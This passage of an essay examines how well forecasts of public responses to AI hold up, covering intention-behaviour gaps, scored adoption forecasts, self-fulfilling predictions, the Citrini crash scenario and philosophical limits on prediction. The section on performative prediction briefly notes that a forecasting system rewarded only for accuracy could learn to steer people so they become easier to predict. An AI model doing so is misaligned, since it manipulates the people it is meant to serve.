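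The psychologists' mistake about life satisfaction in 2020 resembles the one Gilbert and Wilson described. The psychologists may have imagined the pandemic vividly and forgotten that people would adjust to it, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### Saying and doing

Predicting one's own behaviour should be easier than predicting one's feelings, because people have some control over it. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined the results of hundreds of studies and found a correlation of 0.53 between what people intended to do and what they did. He and Thomas Webb later estimated that people carry out their intentions about half the time. People rarely take up something like exercise after saying they won't, so most wrong predictions come from people who meant to do something and didn't.

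When people's intentions change, their behaviour changes less. Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments in which a treatment, such as a health campaign, had changed what people intended to do. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, workers who got bad news about automation said they were more likely to join a union. Webb and Sheeran's results suggest that the effect on actual membership would be perhaps half as large as the effect on intentions.

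But the rate can be much lower than half. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about one person signed a petition for every fourteen who had promised to. Most research on intentions concerns things people want for themselves, such as losing weight. People may be less likely to follow through on political action because one signature makes so little difference. A union predicting turnout at a protest over AI would do better to use the share of people who kept similar promises in the past than to assume half.

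People can also be less hostile in practice than they say they will be. In the 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels and restaurants. Only one refused to serve them. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those who replied said no. The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who had served the couple, and it is easier to refuse a hypothetical guest than one who is present. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that she would never use an AI doctor might use one when the alternative is a three-week wait.

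For new technology, the most useful evidence comes from marketing research. Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta (2007) found that what people said they would buy predicted sales better for existing products than for new ones, and better over short periods than long ones. Both findings give reason to doubt surveys that ask people in 2026 how they will use the AI of 2035.

### Scored forecasts about AI

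Many AI forecasts concern what AI can do, and these have lately been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of these forecasts. He had expected models to reach 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Forecasts of adoption and public reaction need a separate check.

Several of these have now resolved. "Superforecasters" in the table are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

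| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| American work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |

The first and last rows come from a survey of 421 people, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The forecasters started from an out-of-date revenue figure, but that explains only part of their error. Many expected revenue to double or triple each year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

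Revenue is a decent measure of adoption because people don't usually keep paying for things they find useless. But it depends on both the number of customers and how much each one spends, so a few software companies could double it without anyone new using AI. Revenue forecasts haven't all been too low. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections, and Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

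The work-hours forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the typical expert predicted 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The survey behind the question had already found a share of about 4.1% in November 2024, so the experts were in effect predicting no growth for a year. They may have had an older, lower estimate in mind. To get from 5.7% to 18% by 2030, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year, which is slower than it grew in 2025. But the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* explains that the figures depend on workers remembering how much they used AI, so a small change may not mean much.

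By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected the share of Americans naming it as the country's top problem to rise to 2%, from between 0.38% and 0.45% when the survey began. If they had predicted no change, their error would have been less than a fifth as large. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought that job losses and safety worries would lead more people to name technology. The forecasters may have assumed that other people would soon be as worried as they were. Most of the 421 had found the survey through an AI newsletter or its social media account, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

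#### Jobs

Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and they have been right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people in the AI industry have been right about how quickly AI would improve, and asks where the job losses are. The main disagreement, however, is about 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the panel's typical expert, who expects white-collar employment to grow by 2%, with industry leaders who predict unemployment of at least 10–20%.

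In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted that computers would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within about five years. He gave two reasons for his mistake in a June 2026 interview, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). The first was that "healthcare is elastic". If AI lets a radiologist read 50% more scans, but cheaper scans lead doctors to order 50% more of them, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. The second was that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to anyone.

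Hinton knew far more than most people about the technology, but he misjudged how doctors and patients would respond to it and what radiologists do all day. Townhall, a conservative site, treats the case as a warning against regulating AI, but one forecast is weak evidence for that conclusion.

#### Opinion and daily life

Some of the panel's most interesting forecasts won't resolve for years. For example, its typical expert expects 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030. Other forecasts may never resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), about two-thirds of experts and of the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. To score that forecast, researchers would have to agree on how to measure meaningful relationships and start measuring them soon.

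### Would better forecasters help?

Some people are much better at forecasting than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a big advantage, but over a horizon of less than a year.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, whose questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it. A year earlier the professionals had won clearly. Good forecasts on ordinary questions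 are therefore getting cheap, and a town council could soon afford hundreds of them.

Governments often need conditional forecasts, such as whether protests would be smaller if they paid people who lost their jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. AI systems have probably improved since, but nobody has published a good measure of how much.

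The predictability of events themselves may also limit accuracy. A 2010 study of sports results and film takings found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, had errors only 3–6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that this understates the markets' skill, since leagues try to make games hard to predict. No one designs elections or protests that way, so there may be more room to improve predictions of them. In the pandemic tournaments, though, accuracy depended much more on what was being predicted than on how good the team was.

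### Which targets have been predictable

Forecasters have done best over short horizons, when the target moved slowly and had been measured the same way for years. The use of generative AI among American adults nearly meets these conditions. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that it had risen by 10 percentage points in a year to 54.6%. Extending that trend for another nine months would have predicted about 62% for May 2026, which is what the survey found. But it is easy to choose the right trend in hindsight, and the people who extended past trends in AI revenue predicted about half the true figure.

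A transition is likely to end the conditions that made these targets predictable. Suppose unemployment in a town barely moves for 119 months and then doubles in the 120th. A forecaster who predicted no change every month would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss the doubling. Most published accuracy records have this problem to some degree, because most months are calm.

The pandemic is a better test because it wasn't a calm period. But many of the measures drifted back towards normal within a year, so a method that predicted a return to the past average would eventually seem accurate. If AI permanently changes how much people work, the same method would become less accurate every year. Economic disruption can have lasting effects. American factory workers who lost out to Chinese imports, for example, were still worse off nearly two decades later.

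Revising forecasts often would help with some of this. Six months of new data cut the error of the teams that entered both tournaments by about a fifth, so a government that updates its forecasts twice a year should do better than one that relies on a report written before the layoffs began. A worker choosing a three-year degree can't revise her decision as easily, and she needs long-range forecasts, which have the weakest record.

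## Does publishing a prediction change what people do?

A student who reads in 2026 that AI will take over accounting may choose another subject. If thousands of students do the same, employers could run short of accountants, and the forecast will look wrong partly because people believed it. When a published prediction affects the events it predicts, social scientists call this reflexivity. It makes any forecaster's record harder to interpret, because nobody can see what would have happened without the forecast.

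### Bank runs and heeded warnings

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails in 1932 because its customers hear a rumour that it can't pay them.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million. It has $10 million in cash and $90 million in good loans, but if it has to sell the loans quickly, buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar. If customers withdraw $50 million, the bank uses up its cash and sells $50 million of loans for $40 million. It then has $40 million of loans left and still owes $40 million, so further withdrawals would ruin it. A prediction that the bank will fail, or that it will survive, is therefore correct if enough people believe it. Deposit insurance weakens this effect, because an insured customer loses nothing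 by ignoring a prediction of failure.

In a 1936 paper, Merton discussed predictions that stop themselves from coming true. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Merton argued that this prediction helped persuade workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx described.

A warning that people act on can be hard to tell from a false alarm. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would misread the year 2000 as 1900. Firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so some of the spending was probably wasted. But those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired.

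### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecaster can often be right even when her audience reacts to her forecast, and Herbert Simon published a parallel result about election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani considered markets. For example, if a forecaster predicts a high price for wheat, farmers plant more and the price comes out lower. Simon considered voters who switch to the predicted winner or rally to the predicted loser.

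Suppose a college publishes a forecast $p$ of the share of its accounting graduates who won't find an accounting job within a year. A gloomier forecast puts off more students, so those who still graduate face less competition. The share who actually fail to find a job is

$$R(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p .$$

If the college predicts that everyone will find a job, 80% won't, but if it predicts that 80% won't find one, the share falls to 40%. It needs a forecast that is still correct after students have reacted, so it solves $p = 0.8 - 0.5p$, where $p$ is the share who won't find a job, and gets $p = 0.8/1.5$, or about 0.53. If it publishes 53%, enough students stay away to make the forecast correct.

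A forecast that matches the outcome even after people react to it always exists if their reaction is bounded (the outcome stays within the range of possible forecasts, here 0% to 100%) and continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump). At a forecast of 0%, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher. Because the outcome never jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point from 0% to 100%.

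Policies can easily violate the second condition. Suppose a government guarantees jobs to graduates only if at least 50% of them are forecast not to find work. With the guarantee, 20% don't find work, and without it 80% don't. Any forecast of 50% or more is then too high and any lower forecast is too low, so no forecast can be correct.

The theorem also isn't enough to find the correct forecast, because the college needs to know $R$. Suppose it assumes students react as above, but they are less easily put off and $R(p)$ is really $0.8 - 0.2p$. It will publish 53%, and the outcome will be 69%. The college could try to learn by trial and error, publishing each year's outcome as the next year's forecast. If students did react as above, a first forecast of 80% would lead to outcomes of 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, getting closer to 53%. But if the reaction were stronger, with $R(p) = 1 - p$, the outcomes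 would alternate between 20% and 80% forever and never reach the correct answer of 50%. Trial and error also requires the situation to repeat, and society goes through a transition to advanced AI only once.

The correct forecast may not be the most useful one. If the college published 80%, its forecast would be badly wrong, but a smaller share of its graduates would be without accounting jobs. The college might be tempted to exaggerate every year, until students noticed and stopped believing its forecasts.

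### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020. For example, a bank's model might predict that a borrower is likely to default. The bank then charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it. If $\theta$ stands for a model's settings, $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from using it and $\ell$ for its error, the stable settings $\theta_S$ satisfy

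$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] .$$

If the published prediction is a single number and $\ell$ is the squared error, this reduces to Grunberg and Modigliani's condition $p = R(p)$. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people react weakly enough. This is why the college's trial and error worked in one case but not the other.

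A stable model may be less accurate than another model, because a system can also reduce its errors by making people easier to predict. If a company rewards its forecasting system only for accuracy, it might end up with a system that steers people.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the idea to financial markets, where many traders may soon act on similar AI predictions at once. Its model predicts faster crashes in which assets fall together more closely. In the model's simulated price paths, the correlation between assets during a crash rises from 0.72 in 2010 to 0.88 in 2024. Because these figures are simulated, they show what the theory implies and are not evidence that it is right.

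### A crash set in 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research (2026), a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* with Alap Shah. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak. Citrini called it a thought exercise and "a scenario, not a prediction". The story goes roughly like this:

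1. AI becomes so good at programming that companies can threaten to build their own software instead of renting it. Software makers lose income, lay off staff and spend the savings on AI.
2. Other firms do the same. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled but its total costs have fallen, so weak sales don't make it stop.
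3. Laid-off professionals cut their spending after their savings run down. The best-paid tenth of Americans do more than half of all consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar jobs cuts spending on non-essentials by 3–4%.
4. Software companies that borrowed against steady subscriptions default, and some of the losses reach life insurers.
5. People with excellent credit records struggle to pay their mortgages, and house prices in San Francisco fall by 11% in a year.

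The government in the story is slow to help. Each round of layoffs pays for better AI, which leads to the next round.

### How much of the fall came from the essay?

The social media post that launched the essay got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*, though far fewer people can have read the essay's full 7,000 words. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by 1.7%. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first AI sell-off "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

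But investors had other news that day. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reports that Anthropic released a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM, which sells computers and services for COBOL systems, had its worst day since 2000. President Trump had also announced new tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down his old ones. The table uses figures from City AM and from Globes' *הדוח האפוקליפטי שהפחיד את המשקיעים בוול סטריט*, a report in Hebrew.

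| Shares that fell on Monday | Likely reasons |
|---|---|
| American Express, Visa, Mastercard, KKR and Blackstone | Citrini's essay named them, but investors had worried for weeks about AI and loans to software firms |
| IBM (13.2%) | Anthropic's COBOL tool |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler (over 9% each) | The essay, or recent AI product launches |
| American Eagle, Ralph Lauren and Yeti | New tariffs |

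The essay probably affected some of the companies Citrini named. American Express, for example, sells neither mainframes nor imported clothes, so neither the COBOL tool nor the tariffs obviously explain its fall. Nobody can say how much the essay contributed to the fall in the wider indexes. IBM is one of the Dow's 30 companies, so part of the Dow's drop had a separate cause, and the S&P 500 falls 1% many times in most years.

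An event study can remove some of this noise by comparing a share's return with what its usual relationship to the market would predict. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes one for 24 February. It found that shares in companies selling AI agents barely moved on average, while shares in financial firms that would use the agents did worse. But the study also covers the day before and the day after, so it can't separate the effect of the essay from that of the COBOL tool or the tariffs. Minute-by-minute prices might do better, because the essay was public before trading opened on Monday.

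Investors were also unusually jumpy. Earlier that month, transport shares had one of their worst days ever after a former maker of karaoke machines announced AI tools for freight, but many soon recovered most of their losses. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* argues that so many investors had bet on AI going well that a hypothetical risk was reason enough to sell. If so, another gloomy essay might have had the same effect. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares the reaction to the panic over the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, a panic that newspapers greatly exaggerated.

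The essay's prediction would fulfil itself only if the fall in share prices changed what companies do. In Citrini's story, boards lay off staff after their shares have lost 40–60%. A single Monday's fall is much less likely to lead to layoffs. Government bonds rose that day, as they tended to around major AI releases, but investors often buy bonds when shares fall, whatever the reason.

### Can output grow while customers disappear?

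Two days after Citrini's essay came out, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Flight first objected that the data showed no crisis. Job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, and daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures count against the start of Citrini's story, in which layoffs begin in early 2026, but they can't rule out a crisis in 2027.

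Flight also predicts that the spread of AI will follow an S-curve and level off, because reorganising a firm is costly and governments will regulate. But early figures don't show where an S-curve will level off, so adoption could slow before or after AI displaces many workers.

His point about computing power is stronger. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than the world uses now, and rising demand would push up the price. If AI came to cost more than a person for some task, firms would keep the person. How much this protects workers depends on the initial gap between the two costs. If a task costs $30 with a person and $3 with AI, the price of AI would have to rise tenfold before firms stopped switching.

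Flight makes the most interesting objection, which is that output can't surge while total demand collapses. Everything an economy produces goes to consumers, investment, government or foreign buyers, so if output rises, spending by at least one of them must rise too. That is true, but consumer spending can still fall. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. Workers spend 95% of their income and owners spend 40%, so consumers spend 73. Then AI raises output to 104, but workers' income falls to 54 and owners' income rises to 50. Consumers now spend only 71.3, so investment and other spending must rise from 27 to 32.7 to sustain the higher output. A boom in data centres could supply that increase for a while. If the boom ended, output would fall too, as it does in Citrini's story by mid-2027.

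Wages have lagged behind output before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky cited the "Engels' pause" in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen, who named it after Friedrich Engels, estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Allen thinks a similar pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. The example is a good reason not to assume that workers will share the gains from AI within a few years. But Britain's economy kept growing throughout its pause, so the example supports Citrini's claim about wages and not its claim about a collapse.

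The collapse depends mostly on debt. Krugman argues that when AI makes some things cheaper, people who keep their jobs have more to spend on other things, which makes up for what the losers stop buying. He allows that losers who are deep in debt may be an exception, because they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but Citrini's story is about such people, including professionals who took out thirty-year mortgages expecting to keep their salaries. So it is more useful to ask how much debt exposed workers and software firms carry than whether the essay breaks the rules of accounting.

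Government policy is the other weak link in the story. Flight thinks democracies would respond to mass layoffs with new rules and spending. In the simulations of *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, redistribution that is fast and large enough fully offsets the lost demand. The paper also sets out what would substantially count against a crisis by 2028:

- Wages in the occupations most exposed to AI grow at least as fast as the average.
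- New kinds of work that complement AI appear at least as quickly as new jobs did in earlier waves of automation.
- Prices fall by more than wages do, so the typical household can buy more.
- Defaults on mortgages and private loans don't rise in the exposed sectors.

If governments read Citrini's essay and prepare emergency payments, the crisis might never happen, and the essay would look foolish, as the warnings about the year 2000 did. It would look just as foolish if Flight is right and there was never much danger.

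### When a prediction becomes a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. The industry roughly kept to that pace for about forty years, partly because companies used his prediction, known as Moore's law, to plan. Sarma and colleagues note that the American chip industry's association used it as the baseline for its official technology roadmaps. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone knew that a company that didn't keep pace would fall behind its competitors.

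A shared date helps companies that depend on each other. Firms that make chip-printing machines have to start developing them years before anyone uses them. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of components on a chip by 32 in a decade, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about 10. A machine maker who planned for the slower pace would have had nothing to sell to customers who planned for the faster one.

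Even though people believed Moore's law, engineers still had to find ways to shrink the components on a chip, and progress slowed in the 2010s as this became harder and more expensive. People also remember Moore's law because it worked. Many other confident targets, such as those for fusion power, attracted money and talent but were still missed.

Moore's prediction had an unusually strong effect because the people who read it could also make it come true. AI companies and their investors are a similar audience for forecasts of advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic forecasts may speed up development by attracting funding and talent, and that pessimistic ones may slow it. Both effects seem likely, but nobody has measured their size.

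### Do alarming stories make people careful?

People who publish alarming scenarios about AI usually hope that readers will take precautions. Readers might instead race to build AI first, or give up. There is some evidence for all three responses, most of it from subjects other than AI.

The best evidence for **precaution** comes from health campaigns. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of frightening messages, covering about 27,000 participants in total. On average, the messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour about 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. Messages that told people what they could do worked better, and the researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired. However, people who read a prediction that office work will end have no remedy as simple as the vaccine a health message can recommend.

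Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) got less encouraging results when they tested 11 messages about climate change on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomy message raised the proportion of people willing to share climate information on social media by 12 percentage points, more than any other message. But none of the messages made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and the gloomy one made them do less. The reaction to warnings about AI looks similar so far. Citrini's essay went viral, but the pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment didn't make people more willing to sign a petition.

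Alarming forecasts have sometimes led governments to race. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States expanded its own programme in response. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

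Something similar may have happened with AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was also in a good position to know. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, in which a race with China ends in disaster. When asked about pausing AI development, he worried that China might not pause too.

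The evidence for **resignation** is weaker. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, workers who got bad news about automation were less likely to say they would vote. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 young people in ten countries, 56% agreed that climate change meant humanity was doomed, but people can say this and still go to college and save for a house. The economist Joel Slemrod found in the 1980s that Americans saved less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. That could be resignation or a sensible response to a shorter expected future, but other changes over the same years could also explain it.

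How readers respond to a prediction probably depends on what they can do about it. A government worried about a rival can speed up its own development. An office worker can't prevent mass layoffs alone, so an author who wants her to act should probably suggest something specific, such as joining a union or backing a particular bill.

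## Can anyone predict responses to changes that cannot yet be described?

A college can forecast demand for accountants because it knows what accountants do, but no college in 1930 could have forecast demand for web designers, because nobody had thought of websites. Over a long transition, people will respond to many things that nobody has thought of yet. Some philosophers have argued that this limits prediction in a way that more data and better forecasters can't fix.

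### Popper and the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Historicism was his word for the belief that social science can work out the course of history in advance, as he thought Karl Marx had tried to do. His argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict how knowledge will grow.
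3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise after a century of antibiotics and nuclear weapons. Popper thought that even someone who regards ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept it. He defended the second premise by pointing out that if we could work out today what we will only discover tomorrow, we would already know it today. He argued that no predictor, human or machine, however clever, can calculate its own future results before it has produced them, and that the same is true of a whole society of scientists predicting one another.

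Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When her friend asks what a wheel is, she describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and realises that she has just invented it herself, so nobody will invent it later.

MacIntyre was arguing against managers and officials who claim authority by saying they can predict how people will behave. In *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*, Blakely traces MacIntyre's critique of the social sciences to the anti-elitist humanism of Britain's first New Left. MacIntyre did accept that social life has regular patterns, such as more colds in winter, and that people can predict a good deal from them even when they can't explain them.

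### What the argument leaves open

Both versions are about the content of a discovery, but people can sometimes predict a discovery without knowing its content. A Stone Age forecaster who predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads would have been right without inventing anything. In 2000 a doctor could have predicted a malaria vaccine within thirty years without knowing what would be in it. Moore's law described the pace of improvement in computer chips decades before anyone knew how to make the later ones.

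Popper's conclusion also sounds broader than his premises allow. If knowledge influences history without determining all of it, we can still predict the parts that don't depend on exactly what people discover. Popper accepted this and said his argument allowed conditional forecasts. Mises Wire describes a related objection, that Marx only pointed to tendencies and never made unconditional predictions. If that is right, Popper's argument doesn't apply to Marx.

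Some human responses depend very little on the details of a change. A forecaster in 1820 could have predicted trouble if she knew only that a new machine would take away much of farm labourers' winter income. She would not have needed to know whether it threshed wheat or wove cloth. In early 2019 nobody could have described the virus that causes COVID-19, but it was fairly safe to predict that people would avoid crowds if a new disease started killing their neighbours.

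Predicting responses from past cases only works if the forecaster knows what kind of event is coming. The engineers who linked computers in the late 1960s mainly wanted to share scarce machines. Someone who asked then how the public would respond might have studied how laboratories share equipment. The history of newspapers, shops and courtship would have been a better guide, but they would have had little reason to choose it.

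Responses can also be inventions. An observer in 1830 could have predicted that labourers would be angry, but would have found it much harder to predict compulsory unemployment insurance, which Britain introduced in 1911 and which made losing a job less frightening. People have reacted to danger and lost income in much the same ways for centuries, but the institutions they build afterwards are often new. Popper's argument is therefore probably a bigger problem for predicting how people adapt than for predicting how they first react.

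### When the change alters what people want

Even an accurate description of the future may not tell people how much they would like it. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, makes this argument about the decision to have a first child. In standard decision theory, the expected value of an option $a$ is

$$EV(a) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid a)\,V(o_i) .$$

Here $P(o_i \mid a)$ is the chance of outcome $o_i$ if she chooses $a$, and $V(o_i)$ is how good that outcome would be for her. Paul's argument is about the values, unlike most arguments about forecasting, which are about the probabilities.

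She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Until then she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or terrifying, so she has no basis for giving the experience a value.

Paul thinks having a first child is like this, because looking after other people's children is too different. It also often changes the parent's core preferences, for example by making her care less about her career. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches something that only experience can teach and changes the person who has it. Cautious rules don't help either, because a chooser who wants to avoid the worst outcome still has to know which outcome is worst. Someone might correctly guess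 that she'll love being a parent, but Paul says that luck doesn't make her choice rational.

Critics have mostly replied that people know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who helped bring up a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Paul answers that parenthood may not be transformative for such a person. Her answer is consistent, but it makes Paul's claim hard to test, because anyone who predicts the experience well no longer counts as someone for whom it is transformative.

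In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that partial knowledge is often enough to judge how desirable an experience would be. They imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, and it seems rational to look even though nobody can describe what they saw. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's ratings is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for her, and so isn't choosing authentically. Chang goes further than most critics in *Transformative Choices*, arguing that choices of Paul's kind, in which a later event transforms the chooser, pose no problem for the standard theory.

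A forecaster can ignore the dispute about authenticity. If 80 of 100 new parents say they are glad they had a child, she can predict that roughly 80% of similar people will be glad, without knowing what parenthood feels like. It is harder for her to decide who counts as similar. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives a hypothetical example in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will decline one can't rely on either figure.

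This problem is much worse with transformative technology, because no earlier group has lived through the change. People who already rely on AI for most of their work or companionship may be the closest comparison, but many of them chose it, so their reports could mislead anyone predicting how people with no choice will feel. People also make ordinary mistakes in predicting their own feelings, but researchers can measure those mistakes once enough people have experienced the event.

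### A society with different preferences

The historian E. P. Thompson described in 1967 how factories changed English workers' attitudes to time. Before the factories, many had worked in bursts and taken Mondays off. According to Thompson, employers taught the first generation of factory workers that time was important, the second generation campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. A survey of the first generation might have predicted resistance to working by the clock quite well, but it would have been a poor guide to their grandchildren's disputes over overtime pay.

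Transformative technological change alters people's underlying preferences, so the usual economic method for dealing with changing habits doesn't fit. That method, which Robert Lucas recommended, models those preferences and assumes they stay fixed.

A society choosing whether to make such a change also has to decide whose preferences count. Richard Pettigrew has proposed that a person facing a transformative choice should combine the values of her past, present and future selves, much as a vote combines the views of different people. In a simplified version for a society with only present and future preferences, the value of an option $a$ is

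$$V(a) = (1-w)\,V_{\text{now}}(a) + w\,V_{\text{later}}(a) ,$$

where $w$ is the weight on future preferences. Suppose people today rate a life without paid work at 3 out of 10 and their present life at 6. After living without paid work for twenty years, they would rate it at 8 and the old life at 4. The change then scores $3 + 5w$ and staying put scores $6 - 2w$, so the change wins if $w$ is more than about 0.43.

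A government could not learn from a survey what $w$ should be. An 8 after the change also may not mean the same as an 8 before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are hard to make. Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as other people. That objection is weaker for a society, because many of the people affected in fifty years will be other people.

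People who oppose a transition may therefore come to approve of it, but that wouldn't show they had been wrong to oppose it. Some may resist because they expect their preferences to change. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who knows he will inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. Similarly, a voter might want to restrict AI companions because she expects people to become very fond of them. Pollsters who asked only whether people would enjoy having one would not learn her reason.

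### Possibilities missing from the list

Decision theorists have a separate literature on unawareness, which means never having thought of a possibility. This differs from giving an event a probability of zero, which should make a person willing to bet everything that it won't happen. A person who has never thought of the event can't bet on it either way.

Standard Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise probabilities as evidence arrives, only lets them rule possibilities out. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tried to describe how a reasonable person adds new ones. In their model, each possible state of the world says what every available action would lead to. With $n$ actions and $m$ possible results, the number of conceivable states is

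$$m^n .$$

A government with two policies, each of which might lead to calm or unrest, faces four possible states, one for each combination of results. If it realises that a third result is possible, such as mass emigration, there are nine. If it instead thinks of a third policy, there are eight, because each of the original four splits in two depending on whether the new policy would lead to calm or unrest. Karni and Vierø's historical examples include Columbus, who could not have listed a new continent among the possible results of sailing west.

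Their rule is that the old possibilities keep their relative odds:

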